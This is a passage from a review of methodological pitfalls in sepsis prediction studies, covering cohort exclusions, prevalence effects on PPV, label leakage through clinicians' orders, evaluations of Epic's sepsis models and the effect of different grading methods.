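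Incomplete records can remove more patients than any medical criterion. *Organ-Agents* (2025), which describes a system that simulates patients' physiology, gives a count for each exclusion in one of its cohorts:

| Reason for exclusion | Patients |
|---|---|
| Measurements missing during the ICU stay | 11,853 |
| No information on sepsis or death | 4,257 |
| No baseline measurements | 2,912 |
| Under 18 | 1,534 |
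| Left or died within 24 hours, for reasons unrelated to sepsis | 1,096 |
| Sepsis diagnosed before the ICU | 891 |

Missing information accounts for 84% of the 22,543 exclusions. Requiring particular blood tests can also exclude many patients. *The prognostic value of the combined neutrophil-to-lymphocyte ratio (NLR) and neutrophil-to-platelet ratio* started with 76,943 ICU admissions in MIMIC-IV and ended with 1,263 sepsis patients, partly because it required four kinds of blood cell count. Its final sample is about 4% of the size of the one in *MIMIC-Sepsis*.

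Patients with complete records also tend to be sicker, as the SOFA-2 data showed. Shao and colleagues excluded anyone missing more than 20% of their data, and half of their patients without sepsis were on a ventilator. A model that distinguishes well between patients with and without sepsis in this group may perform differently in patients with milder illness and fewer tests.

Some teams exclude whole hospitals. Moor and colleagues dropped every eICU hospital where fewer than 15% of patients met Sepsis-3, reasoning that these hospitals' records were probably too poor to show all their septic patients. This is plausible, but the rule also drops hospitals that really did have little sepsis, and the team acknowledges that its exclusions may introduce selection effects. After the remaining filters, only 8% of the 56,765 eICU stays had sepsis, presumably because the filters removed the many cases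 that began before ICU admission or in the first four hours after it. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* dropped only hospitals with no recorded sepsis, but that still removed 80 of the 208.

Readers cannot always tell from a paper's description which patients were included. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists "lack of sepsis onset" among the reasons for excluding eICU data. This probably refers to hospitals with no recorded sepsis, not to individual patients without it, since 95% of the study's cohort did not have sepsis.

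Some patients are also left out because record systems changed. *Early Prediction of Mortality in Critical Care Setting in Sepsis Patients* uses MIMIC-III only from 2008 onwards, partly because antibiotic prescriptions are easier to obtain for those years. This excludes the older part of the database, from 2001 to 2008, which contains 34,154 ICU stays, more than half of the total. The labels are more reliable and the patients more recent as a result, but the sample is much smaller.

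Keeping the older records carries a different risk. If an older system recorded few antibiotics, a program will label few of its patients septic, and a model might score well by recognising the older records. On MIMIC-III, the model built by Ou and Li reached an AUROC of 0.996, and every other model they tried also did unusually well. They suspect a cohort effect and warn that the result does not show that the model is ready for use. They don't identify the cause, but their 46,676 admissions are too many to have come from the newer system alone.

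Privacy rules can also lead to patients being left out. MIMIC-III records the age of anyone over 89 as about 300 to disguise it, and Shao and colleagues include only patients aged 18 to 89. Their study therefore omits the oldest patients, who are at high risk from sepsis.

### The patients a deployed model meets

A hospital that installs a warning model usually runs it on every patient. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019) examined a model supplied by Epic, a maker of hospital record software, on 15 units, including four ICUs, at five hospitals. About every two hours, the software scored every inpatient on those units, including people who had arrived with sepsis or had just had surgery.

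A hospital could switch off alerts for some of the patients a study excluded, such as those who are already on antibiotics or had surgery the day before. But some exclusions depend on later events, such as whether patients stayed for 48 hours, returned to the ICU or had complete blood tests by the end of the stay. When a study uses these exclusions, its accuracy figures describe a group that hospital staff cannot identify when a patient has just arrived.

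A study can instead start with all patients, whether or not they have sepsis. *EHR-MPC* (2026), which describes a system for planning sepsis treatment, samples 36,930 patients from more than 30 critical care units in eight hospitals, in proportion to the number of patients each unit treats. Of these patients, 11.2% had sepsis. The team chose a broad sample to match the conditions in which the system would work. A warning model still needs a rule for patients who already have sepsis, but researchers can report results for these patients separately instead of removing them.

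### How the design sets prevalence

Prevalence, the share of patients with sepsis, depends on the study's design as well as on the hospital. Nercessian and colleagues drew 123,413 stays from the eICU database, of which 5,638 (4.6%) involved sepsis. Ou and Li used 22,670 stays from the same database, and 20% involved sepsis because their benchmark contains four patients without sepsis (controls) for each patient with it. Ou and Li had somewhat fewer septic stays (about 4,500) but far fewer controls (about 18,000, compared with about 118,000).

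This is called case-control sampling. It makes training faster and gives the model a better balance of examples, and if researchers choose the controls at random it should leave the AUROC about the same. It does change the PPV:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a model has a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. Among 1,000 patients with the Emory cohort's sepsis prevalence of 5.6%, 56 have sepsis, and the model flags about 45 of them. It also flags about 189 of the other 944, so 45 of its 234 alerts are correct. That is a PPV of 19%, or about four false alarms for each correct alert. If 200 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis, the model with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 160 of them and 160 of the other 800. Its PPV would then be 50%, or one false alarm for each correct alert.

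The table applies the same calculation to several cohorts. The PPVs are for this imaginary model, not for the ones the teams built.

| Cohort | Patients or stays | Share with sepsis | PPV at 80% sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nercessian and colleagues, eICU | 123,413 | 4.6% | 16% |
| *DeepAISE*, Emory | 25,820 | 5.6% | 19% |
| Berlin ICUs | 40,132 | 10.3% | 31% |
| Ou and Li, eICU | 22,670 | 20% | 50% |
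| Shao and colleagues, MIMIC-III | 1,634 | 21.4% | 52% |

Moor and colleagues state that they adjusted the prevalence of sepsis in their test data. It ranged from 5% to 37% across their five databases, so they randomly removed patients until each database had a prevalence of 17%. This makes the results easier to compare, but the reported PPV of 39%, at a sensitivity of 80%, applies only at that prevalence. These figures imply a specificity of about 75%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the PPV would be about 14% where 5% of patients have sepsis and about 65% where 37% do.

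Case-control sampling also makes predicted risks too high in ordinary use, but a hospital that knows its own prevalence can correct them. For example, a model might be trained at a prevalence of 20%, where the odds of sepsis are 0.25 (0.20 ÷ 0.80), and used at a prevalence of 5.6%, where the odds are 0.059. If the model gives a patient a risk of 0.50, which is odds of 1, multiplying those odds by 0.059 ÷ 0.25 gives corrected odds of 0.24, or a risk of 0.19. The correction works only if the controls are a random sample of the patients without sepsis.

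No such formula can correct for removing the patients who are hardest to classify. *A Molecular Host Response Assay* studied a blood test meant to distinguish sepsis from inflammation without infection. For one of its validation groups, it started with 775 consecutive ICU patients and excluded the 91 (11.7%) whose infection was only "possible". This is understandable, because nobody could say for certain whether the test was right about those patients. But they are also the patients for whom a doctor would most want a test, and the test is likely to be more accurate among the clearer cases than in practice.

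### Injured patients

Serious injury causes inflammation and can damage the lungs and kidneys even without infection. Some studies exclude such patients. *A Simple Admission-Based Score for Early Mortality Risk Stratification in Non-Shock Sepsis*, for example, leaves out patients with major trauma or inflammation after surgery. But injured patients also develop sepsis, and the standard signs are least helpful for them. *Rare Event Early Detection* therefore builds a separate dataset of 1,570 trauma admissions from MIMIC-III and labels 535 of them as septic.

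The team changed the usual rule to count only blood cultures taken at least 72 hours after the patient entered hospital and, like ASE, to require at least four days of antibiotics. It also dropped the Glasgow Coma Scale from SOFA, because a head injury lowers a patient's score on it with or without an infection, and 45% of these patients had a serious head or neck injury.

The dataset itself includes only patients who were in hospital for at least 48 hours and on a ventilator on at least three days. The team added the ventilation requirement because sepsis became much more common from the third day of ventilation. However, the three days can fall at any point in the admission, and sepsis can itself put a patient on a ventilator, so the requirement may select some patients because they became septic. It also could not be used to select patients on the day of a prediction, because later ventilator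 days count towards it.

Each morning, the models used seven vital signs from the night before to predict whether sepsis would begin in the next 24 hours. Models trained on ordinary Sepsis-3 labels from general ICU patients had an AUROC of 0.50 on the trauma patients, no better than guessing, and one of them predicted sepsis after every night. The best model trained on the trauma labels reached 0.60. Although 34% of the admissions had sepsis, it began after only about 5% of the nights. The best model's PPV was 8%, only slightly above the 5% or so that would come from predicting sepsis after every night.

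The gap between 0.50 and 0.60 suggests that standard labels are a poor guide for injured patients, but does not prove it. The team evaluated every model against the trauma labels, which favours a model trained on them. The two sets of models were also trained on different patients, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the labels from that of the patients.

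## Do models predict sepsis or clinicians' suspicion of it?

A model can match its labels well and still give no useful warning. It may simply recompute the labelling rule, which is possible when its inputs include the measurements that produced the label. It may also pick up signs that a doctor is already worried. An order for a blood culture, a lactate test or an antibiotic usually means that somebody suspects an infection, and that person learns nothing new from an alert triggered by the order. People often call both problems label leakage, but the two have different causes and remedies.

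### Recomputing the rule

Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023), in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, showed how easily a model can relearn a consensus definition. They fitted generalised additive models to about 404,000 measurement points from 620 patients in the surgical ICU in Mannheim. These models add up one curve per input, so you can plot how each input affects the prediction. They measured fit on a scale where 0% means no better than always predicting the average and 100% means reproducing the labels exactly.

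| Label | Inputs that define it | Fit without them | Fit with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver SOFA score | Bilirubin | 26% | 100% |
| Kidney SOFA score | Creatinine and 24-hour urine output | 25% | 95% |
| Sepsis-3 | Suspected infection | 6% | 98% |

When the liver model had access to bilirubin, its bilirubin curve rose in steps at the thresholds in the SOFA table. The curves for the other four inputs were flat, although all four had contributed when bilirubin was missing. The kidney model's fit reached only 95% because the kidney score takes the worse of two values, which a sum of curves cannot reproduce exactly.

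The Sepsis-3 model only had to identify whether doctors suspected an infection. Of the 28,122 observations with a suspected infection, 522 had a SOFA score below 2, so the other 98% were labelled as sepsis. The program inferred suspected infection from antibiotics and blood cultures, so the model was mostly detecting doctors' decisions.

The team also trained a neural network to give the liver score from 43 inputs, and it was right 97% of the time. When they replaced bilirubin with its average value in the test data, the network gave a score of 0 in 99.7% of cases and its accuracy fell to 76.3%, about what it would get by always giving 0. The network had learned no other way to detect a failing liver, which matters because many hospital patients have no recent bilirubin result.

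Hagmann and colleagues object to using a measurement such as bilirubin both to create the label and to predict it. They don't call bilirubin a leak, because doctors may properly use the criteria for a disease to diagnose it. A leak gives the model something it should never have had, such as information from the future.

In all their experiments, the model estimated the score at the time of the measurements. They expect forecasts to have the same problem, because a patient's values tend to change slowly and programs often carry the last result forward, but they did not test this. Whether forecasts have the problem probably depends on what the model has to predict. Suppose a patient's creatinine is 2.5 mg/dL at six in the morning and nobody repeats the test before the afternoon. A model that predicts at seven what the kidney score will be at noon can apply the threshold to the six o'clock result.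 It can't use the same method to predict when a patient with normal creatinine will first cross the threshold. The risk is therefore greatest when a study also scores predictions made after onset, as the PhysioNet Challenge did for up to three hours.

To avoid this problem, Hagmann and colleagues suggested forecasting the measurements and then applying the definition to the forecasts. Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler (2026), in *Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs*, tried this on MIMIC-III by training language models to write out each step of the Sepsis-3 rule, using one day of data to predict whether the patient would meet it the next day. The trained models applied the rule almost perfectly, but even the best one forecast the next day's total SOFA score correctly only 24% of the time. It found 39% of the patients who went on to meet the rule, and its other results imply that only about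 a quarter of the patients it flagged met the rule.

A conventional decision-tree model given the same day of data did about as well, with an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.86. Forecasting the patient's condition is much harder than applying the rule, so a nearly perfect score for predictions made a day ahead is suspicious.

Many published studies don't make clear which of these tasks their model performs. *Artificial intelligence based predictive models for early sepsis detection* (González Garcés, Valencia García and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of adult intensive care. Several used severity scores such as SOFA as labels, as predictors or to select patients. In some, the predictors were measured so close to the labelled onset that the model may have been detecting sepsis already under way.

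### What an order gives away

Suppose a doctor becomes worried about a patient at two in the afternoon and orders a blood culture and a lactate test. The patient gets an antibiotic at three. At five, new results raise the SOFA score by 2 points, so the organ dysfunction rule dates the onset of sepsis to that hour. A model has put the patient's risk at 0.08 all day, but when the culture order appears at two, it raises the risk to 0.30 and triggers an alert. A study would count this as a correct prediction with three hours of warning, even though the risk rose only because the doctor had ordered a culture.

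*A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) warned that a model with access to the whole health record might find the diagnosis in the clinicians' first hypotheses, and so confirm their opinion instead of predicting the diagnosis from the patient's condition.

Removing the orders from the inputs doesn't fully solve the problem, because a test result also shows that somebody ordered the test. A normal lactate level may be reassuring about the patient's circulation, but its presence in the record suggests that a doctor was concerned. Some models receive this information directly, as a marker for each missing value or a count of the hours since the last test. Others get it indirectly, from gaps in the data. Many decision-tree models accept these gaps, so a tree can send patients with a lactate result down one branch and those without down another. If the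 software instead fills each gap with the same average value, a model can learn to recognise that value.

How often staff repeat a test carries similar information, since they check a patient more often when they expect trouble. This can make a model more accurate, because experienced nurses and doctors notice things that no monitor records. Such signals are useful for forecasting how many ICU beds a hospital will need, but much less useful in an alert meant for the same nurses and doctors.

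The predictions also depend on local testing habits. If a hospital started measuring lactate in everyone who came to its emergency department, a model that treats the test as a warning sign could raise its risk estimates for thousands of patients whose health had not changed. The model may also underestimate the risk for groups of patients who get fewer tests than others.

### The first Epic model

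Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of one model's accuracy came from predictions made after doctors had begun to act. They studied the first version of Epic's sepsis model, which had antibiotics among its inputs and rescored each patient every 20 minutes. The data came from 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020. Sepsis, defined by either ASE or criteria based on SEP-1, occurred in 4.9% of the stays.

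For each stay, the team took the model's highest score before a cut-off time, then repeated this with earlier cut-offs. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture. In 84.8% of septic stays, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
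| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first of these orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model in the last row is no better at picking out the right patients than random selection, which would also give a PPV of 5%. Blood cultures made the most difference of any single order. The AUROC was 0.53 when the team counted only predictions made before a culture order, and 0.61 when it counted only those made before an order for fluids.

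*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary, concludes that the model "had learned clinician suspicion, not physiology". That goes further than the evidence, because a model also has less data early in a stay. The septic patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues compared patients with similar numbers of orders. The model still did worse before treatment in every group, although the gap was smaller where there were more data.

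They also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but no orders. When they moved the cut-off to the first order, its AUROC fell by 9 points, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUROC of Epic's model fell by 15. The two models differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that more than half of the fall in Epic's came from having to predict earlier, with less data. The rest may have come from the orders.

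Part of the fall may also come from using each patient's highest score. An uninformative model would have an AUROC of about 0.5, but this one's was 0.47, with a plausible range of 0.46 to 0.48, which is slightly worse than guessing. The septic patients met the criteria a median of 5 hours after admission, enough time for about 15 scores, while the median stay without sepsis lasted 86 hours, enough for about 258. As Lichtner points out in the Berlin study of evaluation methods, a longer stay gives a model more chances to produce a high score by accident. If the patients without sepsis kept all their scores while those with sepsis lost every score after the first order, the comparison was biased against the model.

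*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* supports the finding without this difficulty. Across 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023, the median time from the first model's alert to the labelled onset of sepsis was 0 minutes. There is good evidence, then, that the first model gave doctors little useful warning, but it is less certain how far its use of their orders was the cause.

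### The second Epic model

Epic released a second version in 2022, a set of decision trees that each health system trains on its own patients. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran this version on 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts, without showing clinicians the scores. They also repeated the test that Kamran and colleagues had devised.

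Under Sepsis-3, the model's AUROC was 0.89 and its AUPRC 0.24. Neither figure fell when the team counted only predictions made before the first blood culture order, or only those made before the first intravenous antibiotic order. With only predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell to 0.75 but the AUPRC rose to 0.38. The team write in their discussion that they found no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognised sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with the lactate result.

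The results for cultures and antibiotics are less reassuring than they look. Dutta and colleagues dated Sepsis-3 onset to the earliest qualifying culture or antibiotic, and their main analysis already ignored everything after onset. Removing the predictions made after a culture or antibiotic order therefore removed very little. In Michigan, onset depended on organ dysfunction and often came well after the first order, so moving the cut-off had a real effect. The Massachusetts results under SEP-1 fit this explanation, because onset there depended on inflammatory signs and organ dysfunction, and the AUROC fell slightly.

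Lactate is not part of the Sepsis-3 rule, so clinicians can order a lactate test long before the labelled onset. The model could have relied on that test, or on the suspicion that prompted it. However, a model that got worse on the same patients would normally lose AUPRC as well as AUROC. The paper gives no reason for the rise in AUPRC, but a change in the group of patients would explain it.

If the analysis kept only patients who had a lactate order, it dropped most of the people with minor complaints. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 visits, 30 involve sepsis, and doctors order lactate in 200, including 27 of the septic ones. Keeping only those 200 raises the share with sepsis from 3% to 13.5%. The AUPRC from random guessing rises by the same amount, which pulls up the model's AUPRC. The AUROC falls because most of the 800 excluded visits were easy to tell apart from septic ones.

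In the Massachusetts data, 18% of the patients whom triage nurses put in the most urgent category had sepsis, compared with 2.9% overall. Among these urgent patients, the model's AUROC was 0.74 and its AUPRC 0.34, close to the figures before a lactate order. Much of the apparent loss of accuracy may therefore come from comparing sicker patients with one another.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) provide a better test of the second version in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They covered 227,091 visits to four American health systems, including the University of Michigan. They dated sepsis to when a patient first met the Sepsis-3 criteria, or to the first order for an antibiotic, a lactate test or a culture if that came earlier. This changes the cut-off for septic patients but keeps patients who never had a lactate test.

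| Study | Model | Cut-off moved to the first order for | AUROC at the original cut-off | AUROC at the earlier cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamran and colleagues | First | Antibiotics, fluids, lactate or cultures | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Dutta and colleagues, Sepsis-3 | Second | Cultures, or intravenous antibiotics | 0.89 | No decrease |
| Dutta and colleagues, Sepsis-3 | Second | Lactate | 0.89 | 0.75 |
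| Wong and colleagues, Michigan | Second | Antibiotics, lactate or cultures | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Wong and colleagues, other three systems | Second | Antibiotics, lactate or cultures | 0.85–0.92 | 0.82–0.90 |

The AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site. It fell by at most 0.02 when lactate orders alone were the cut-off, which supports the view that the large drop in Massachusetts came from a change in the patients. Among the septic patients the model flagged, the median alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first order, depending on the health system. This is the best evidence so far that a widely used model can identify septic patients before doctors act, and it rules out the idea that sepsis models in general only copy doctors.

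The study does not rule out a weaker version of that idea. Epic advises against using the model's scores from the first hour of a visit if there is no blood count yet, so the team excluded patients who met the criteria in that time. This removed between 10% and 30% of the sepsis cases. Somebody also has to order a blood count, but the test did not treat that order as a sign of suspicion. The model was also in clinical use, so some of its alerts may have prompted the orders that counted as the doctors' own recognition.

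Wong and colleagues also did not report separate results for intensive care. Most of the people in their study were not critically ill, and at two of the four systems half of all visits lasted less than about five hours. A septic patient is easier to tell from someone with a sprained ankle than from another patient on a ventilator. Cultures and lactate tests are also more routine in an ICU, so an order there is probably weaker evidence that the doctor suspects sepsis. The study therefore does not show that a model would lose as little accuracy in an ICU.

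### Can it help to predict what doctors will do?

A Sepsis-3 label requires a culture and antibiotics, so the study by Wong and colleagues includes no cases of untreated sepsis, as they acknowledge. A model trained on these labels therefore learns to find patients in whom doctors will later suspect sepsis, even if it uses no clinicians' orders as inputs.

A model that predicts clinicians' suspicion may still be useful. If it predicts at noon that doctors will start antibiotics at six, and they would have agreed at noon that the patient needed them, the alert could bring treatment forward by six hours. A model trained on thousands of decisions might also help a busy night shift come closer to the standard of an attentive team. *Machine Learning Models for Analysis of Vital Signs Dynamics* takes this approach openly. Its model uses only three routine bedside measurements over an eight-hour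 period, so it cannot simply base its predictions on the doctor's own orders.

A doctor's decision may even be a better target than the computed onset. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) gave 153 clinicians at three medical centres written cases based on eight real patients with sepsis. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 8.8 hours. A model that correctly predicts Sepsis-3 onset six hours ahead could therefore still prompt treatment later than the clinicians would have chosen. However, the study used only eight cases and included none without sepsis. Clinicians may also prescribe sooner when reading a case for a survey than when looking after a full unit.

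A model trained on this target learns the doctors' mistakes along with their good judgement. If doctors often give antibiotics to patients with heart failure, the model will learn to predict that. If they tend to recognise a certain kind of infection late, it will learn the late time as the correct one.

A fair test would first record the earliest sign that clinicians suspected sepsis in every patient, whether or not the patient later had it. It would count an alert as useful only if it came long enough before that sign, perhaps an hour, for someone to examine the patient and act. Patients without sepsis would need comparable periods of observation, so that a long stay did not give the model extra chances to raise a false alarm. Patients with no orders would have to stay in the study. Researchers could then run the same test on a second model that did not use orders, treatments or patterns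 of testing as inputs, to see how much these add.

*Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing* includes parts of such a test. It reports how many septic patients the model flagged before the first order for intravenous antibiotics, including those who had no such order in their first 12 hours. It also gives separate results for the septic patients an alert could help most, those for whom staff had not ordered a sepsis screen or a blood culture within half an hour of triage. An ICU study could also report separate results for patients not yet being investigated for a new infection. Doctors could then review a sample of charts, including some without cultures or antibiotics, to look for infections that nobody suspected at the time.

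## How does the scoring method change the result?

A model that scores a patient every hour produces about 72 scores in a three-day stay. Before researchers can calculate an AUROC, they have to decide which of those scores count. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, the study of eight Berlin ICUs, compares the three usual choices:

- Fixed-time grading counts one score per patient, from a set number of hours before onset.
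- Highest-score grading also counts one score per patient, but takes the highest before onset.
- Hourly grading counts every score before onset. An hour is a positive case if sepsis begins within the prediction horizon, and a negative case otherwise.

Patients without sepsis have no onset, so researchers must choose another end point for them. The simplest is the end of the stay. The alternative is onset matching, in which researchers pair each non-septic patient with a randomly chosen septic patient whose onset hour falls within the length of the non-septic patient's stay. They then use that hour as the non-septic patient's end point and ignore any later data.

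Suppose one patient develops sepsis at hour 30 and another stays for 72 hours without developing it. The septic patient's score is 0.30 at hour 12 and 0.15 at hour 24. The other patient's score is 0.18 at hour 24, 0.35 at hour 50, and 0.04 at hour 66, when the patient is nearly ready to leave. Both patients' other scores are about 0.10.

| Grading method | Patient with sepsis | Patient without sepsis, whole stay | Patient without sepsis, matched to hour 30 |
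|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time, 6 hours before the end point | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Highest score | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Every hour, 6-hour horizon | Hours 24–29 positive, earlier hours negative | All 72 hours negative | All hours before hour 30 negative |

Under fixed-time grading, the model ranks the two patients correctly when the whole stay counts, but wrongly after matching. Under highest-score grading, both results are reversed. With an alert threshold of 0.20, the septic patient's score of 0.30 triggers an alert. This alert is a success under highest-score grading, but a false alarm under hourly grading because it came 18 hours before onset.

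### Longer stays and higher maximum scores

A model that gives every patient a random number each hour should have an AUROC of 0.5, but grading patients by their highest score can lower it. If a septic patient has 20 scores before onset and a patient without sepsis has 60, the highest of the 80 scores is equally likely to be any one of them, so it belongs to the septic patient 20 times in 80. The model's AUROC is then 0.25.

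If matching cuts the longer record to 20 hours, the AUROC returns to 0.5. If the patient without sepsis had instead gone home after 5 hours, the useless model would score 0.80 (20 in 25). The bias can therefore raise or lower the AUROC, depending on which group the researchers observe for longer.

Alarms also become more likely the longer a patient is scored. If each hourly random score has a 2% chance of crossing the threshold, 33% of patients trigger at least one alarm in 20 hours, and 70% do in 60 hours. Real scores change more slowly than random ones, which weakens the effect but does not remove it. The Berlin team consider onset matching strictly necessary when a model is graded on each patient's highest score.

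### One model, three grades, two countries

The Berlin team trained a neural network on MIMIC-IV, the Boston database, to estimate, each hour, the risk of sepsis in the next six hours. They then applied it, without retraining, to the 40,132 Berlin stays, which date from 2012 to 2021. The table gives the AUROC under each grading method, with patients followed to the end of their stay or to day 7, and how much it changed when the team used onset matching instead.

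| Grading method | MIMIC-IV | Change with matching | Berlin | Change with matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour, 6-hour horizon | 0.84 | −0.06 | 0.67 | Very small |
| Fixed time, 6 hours before | Slightly above 0.84 | −0.14 | 0.61 | Very small |
| Highest score | Below 0.84 | +0.04 | About 0.67 | +0.08 |

Matching lowered the fixed-time result so much on MIMIC-IV because it removed easy comparisons. Without matching, the team scored patients without sepsis six hours before the end of their records, when most were stable and about to leave. The model's risk estimates for these patients fell markedly as discharge approached. With matching, the model had to distinguish septic patients from others at a similar point in their stay, many of whom were still quite ill.

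It is less clear why matching made so little difference to the fixed-time and hourly results in Berlin. The model may have learned what patients about to leave a Boston ICU look like, and that pattern may not hold in Berlin, but the study doesn't test this.

The grading method affected which model performed better. The team compared the neural network with logistic regression, a much simpler method based on a weighted sum. The neural network performed better in almost every comparison, but logistic regression did better in Berlin under fixed-time grading without matching.

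A shorter horizon generally made the task easier. With a one-hour horizon, the AUROC on MIMIC-IV reached 0.87 under hourly grading and 0.92 under fixed-time grading. As a check, the team also tried horizons of up to 100 hours, where they expected results close to chance because sepsis is unlikely to be predictable four days ahead. The AUROC did fall towards 0.5, the chance level, on the Berlin data. It stayed higher on MIMIC-IV, which suggests that the model was partly detecting general ill health or practices specific to the Boston hospital.

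### What the fall from 0.84 to 0.67 means

The model clearly did worse in Berlin, but how much worse depends on the grading method. Under hourly grading, the AUROC fell by 0.17 without matching and by 0.11 with it. About a third of the 0.17 drop therefore came from including the hours after the matched end points, which were easy for the model in Boston but not in Berlin.

The label also changed because the Berlin data contained no culture results. The team instead inferred a suspected infection when a patient received antibiotics at least once every 24 hours for at least three days. They dated the suspicion to the start of treatment and sepsis onset to the rise in SOFA score. In MIMIC-IV, only 74% of the patients labelled septic had antibiotics for three days or more, so the other quarter or so would probably not have counted as septic in Berlin.

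The Berlin rule can also add patients. It labelled 77% of patients who received at least three days of antibiotics as septic, compared with 44% under the MIMIC-IV rule. Sicker patients or different prescribing may explain some of the difference, but some probably comes from patients whose doctors never sent a culture.

Both the hospital and the label changed between the two tests, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the fall in AUROC. The team could have tested the same model on MIMIC-IV relabelled with the Berlin rule. If the AUROC had dropped there too, the label would explain at least part of the loss.

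### How many alarms?

A nurse can't tell from an AUROC of 0.67 how often the alarm will go off, so the Berlin team set the threshold to give 80% sensitivity under hourly grading and counted the alarms. They also tried silencing each patient's alarms for four hours after one had sounded.

| Alarms per patient per hour | With sepsis | Without sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Berlin | 0.74 | 0.55 |
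| MIMIC-IV, with silencing | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Berlin, with silencing | 0.18 | 0.14 |

In Berlin, a patient without sepsis would trigger about 13 alarms a day, or about three with silencing. Even with silencing, a unit with 20 such patients would hear nearly three alarms an hour. The team call the rates plausible for an ICU warning system but note that nobody has tested whether staff would accept them. Calling them plausible seems generous for Berlin, where patients without sepsis triggered alarms about three-quarters as often as patients with it.

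The team also calculated net benefit, which credits a model for correct alerts and subtracts a penalty for false ones. The penalty depends on the threshold, which is the level of risk a doctor would require before acting. The model showed a modest benefit at low thresholds on MIMIC-IV and a limited one in Berlin.

### Grading patients or grading predictions

Researchers often call highest-score grading "patient-level" and hourly grading "prediction-level". In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to the second Epic model at three Boston-area hospitals. The data cover 31,951 emergency and inpatient visits, mostly outside intensive care. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the visits. The software updated the scores every 15 minutes, and clinicians did not see them.

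| | Patient level | Prediction level |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each correct one | 6 | 24 |

For the patient-level result, the team took each septic patient's highest score from the eight hours before onset. For everyone else, they took the highest score of the whole visit. They argue that this overstates the model's performance because it leaves out false alarms that septic patients triggered more than eight hours before onset. They also argue that most patients without sepsis had little time to trigger a false alarm, because half of them left within 4.7 hours.

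This bias is the opposite of the one in the Berlin study, where patients without sepsis generally had more hours to reach a high score. It probably explains only part of the Boston gap. A quarter of the patients without sepsis stayed for more than 30 hours, and for them the bias would make the model look worse. Many of those who left quickly must have been only mildly ill, so the model could rank them correctly even without the bias.

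The prediction-level method was also unusually strict. For each hour after admission, Tuttle and colleagues took every patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They calculated an AUROC for each hour and averaged them, so they compared only patients who had been in hospital for the same length of time.

That matters because 72% of the sepsis began within 12 hours of admission, and the model gave far more high scores in the first two hours than later. Unlike the Boston method, pooling all the hours gives a model credit for rating new arrivals as riskier than patients on their third day. This difference may explain why the gap was smaller in two other studies of the same model. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the AUROC fell from 0.82–0.92 by patient to 0.75–0.85 by prediction, with a 12-hour horizon. In Dutta and colleagues'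 study of a locally trained version, it fell from 0.89 to 0.84.

When the Boston team silenced alerts for eight hours after each one, the prediction-level AUROC fell to 0.53. They suggest that early false alarms in patients who later became septic blocked later alerts closer to onset. A hospital that silences alarms to spare its staff may therefore lose some useful ones. The Berlin alarm counts show how many alarms silencing removed, but not how many of those were timely.

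A comparison between models can also change when researchers score whole stays instead of single hours. On MIMIC-IV, the model built by Ou and Li had an hourly AUROC of 0.939, against 0.905 for an older neural network called GRU-D. The AUPRC gap was larger, at 0.474 against 0.299. The researchers then set each model's threshold so that it flagged at least 90% of septic stays before onset. At that setting, patients without sepsis were above the threshold for 6.8% of their hours with the new model and 7.2% with GRU-D, a difference of about six minutes per day.

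SepsisCalc, a third model in the comparison, had a slightly higher AUROC than GRU-D (0.910) but scored patients without sepsis above the threshold for more of their hours (8.5%). The measure also has a weakness, because it counts any alert before onset as finding the patient, even one that came days too early.

### The PhysioNet utility score

None of these methods puts a value on the timing of each alert. The organisers of the PhysioNet Challenge 2019 tried to do so by awarding points for every hour, depending on whether the model alerted and when sepsis began. Reyna and colleagues drew the points as straight lines between a few fixed times, which give these values:

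| Hour being graded | Points for an alert | Points for no alert | Gain from alerting |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 12 hours before onset | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 9 hours before | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 6 hours before | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| At onset | 0.33 | −1.33 | 1.67 |
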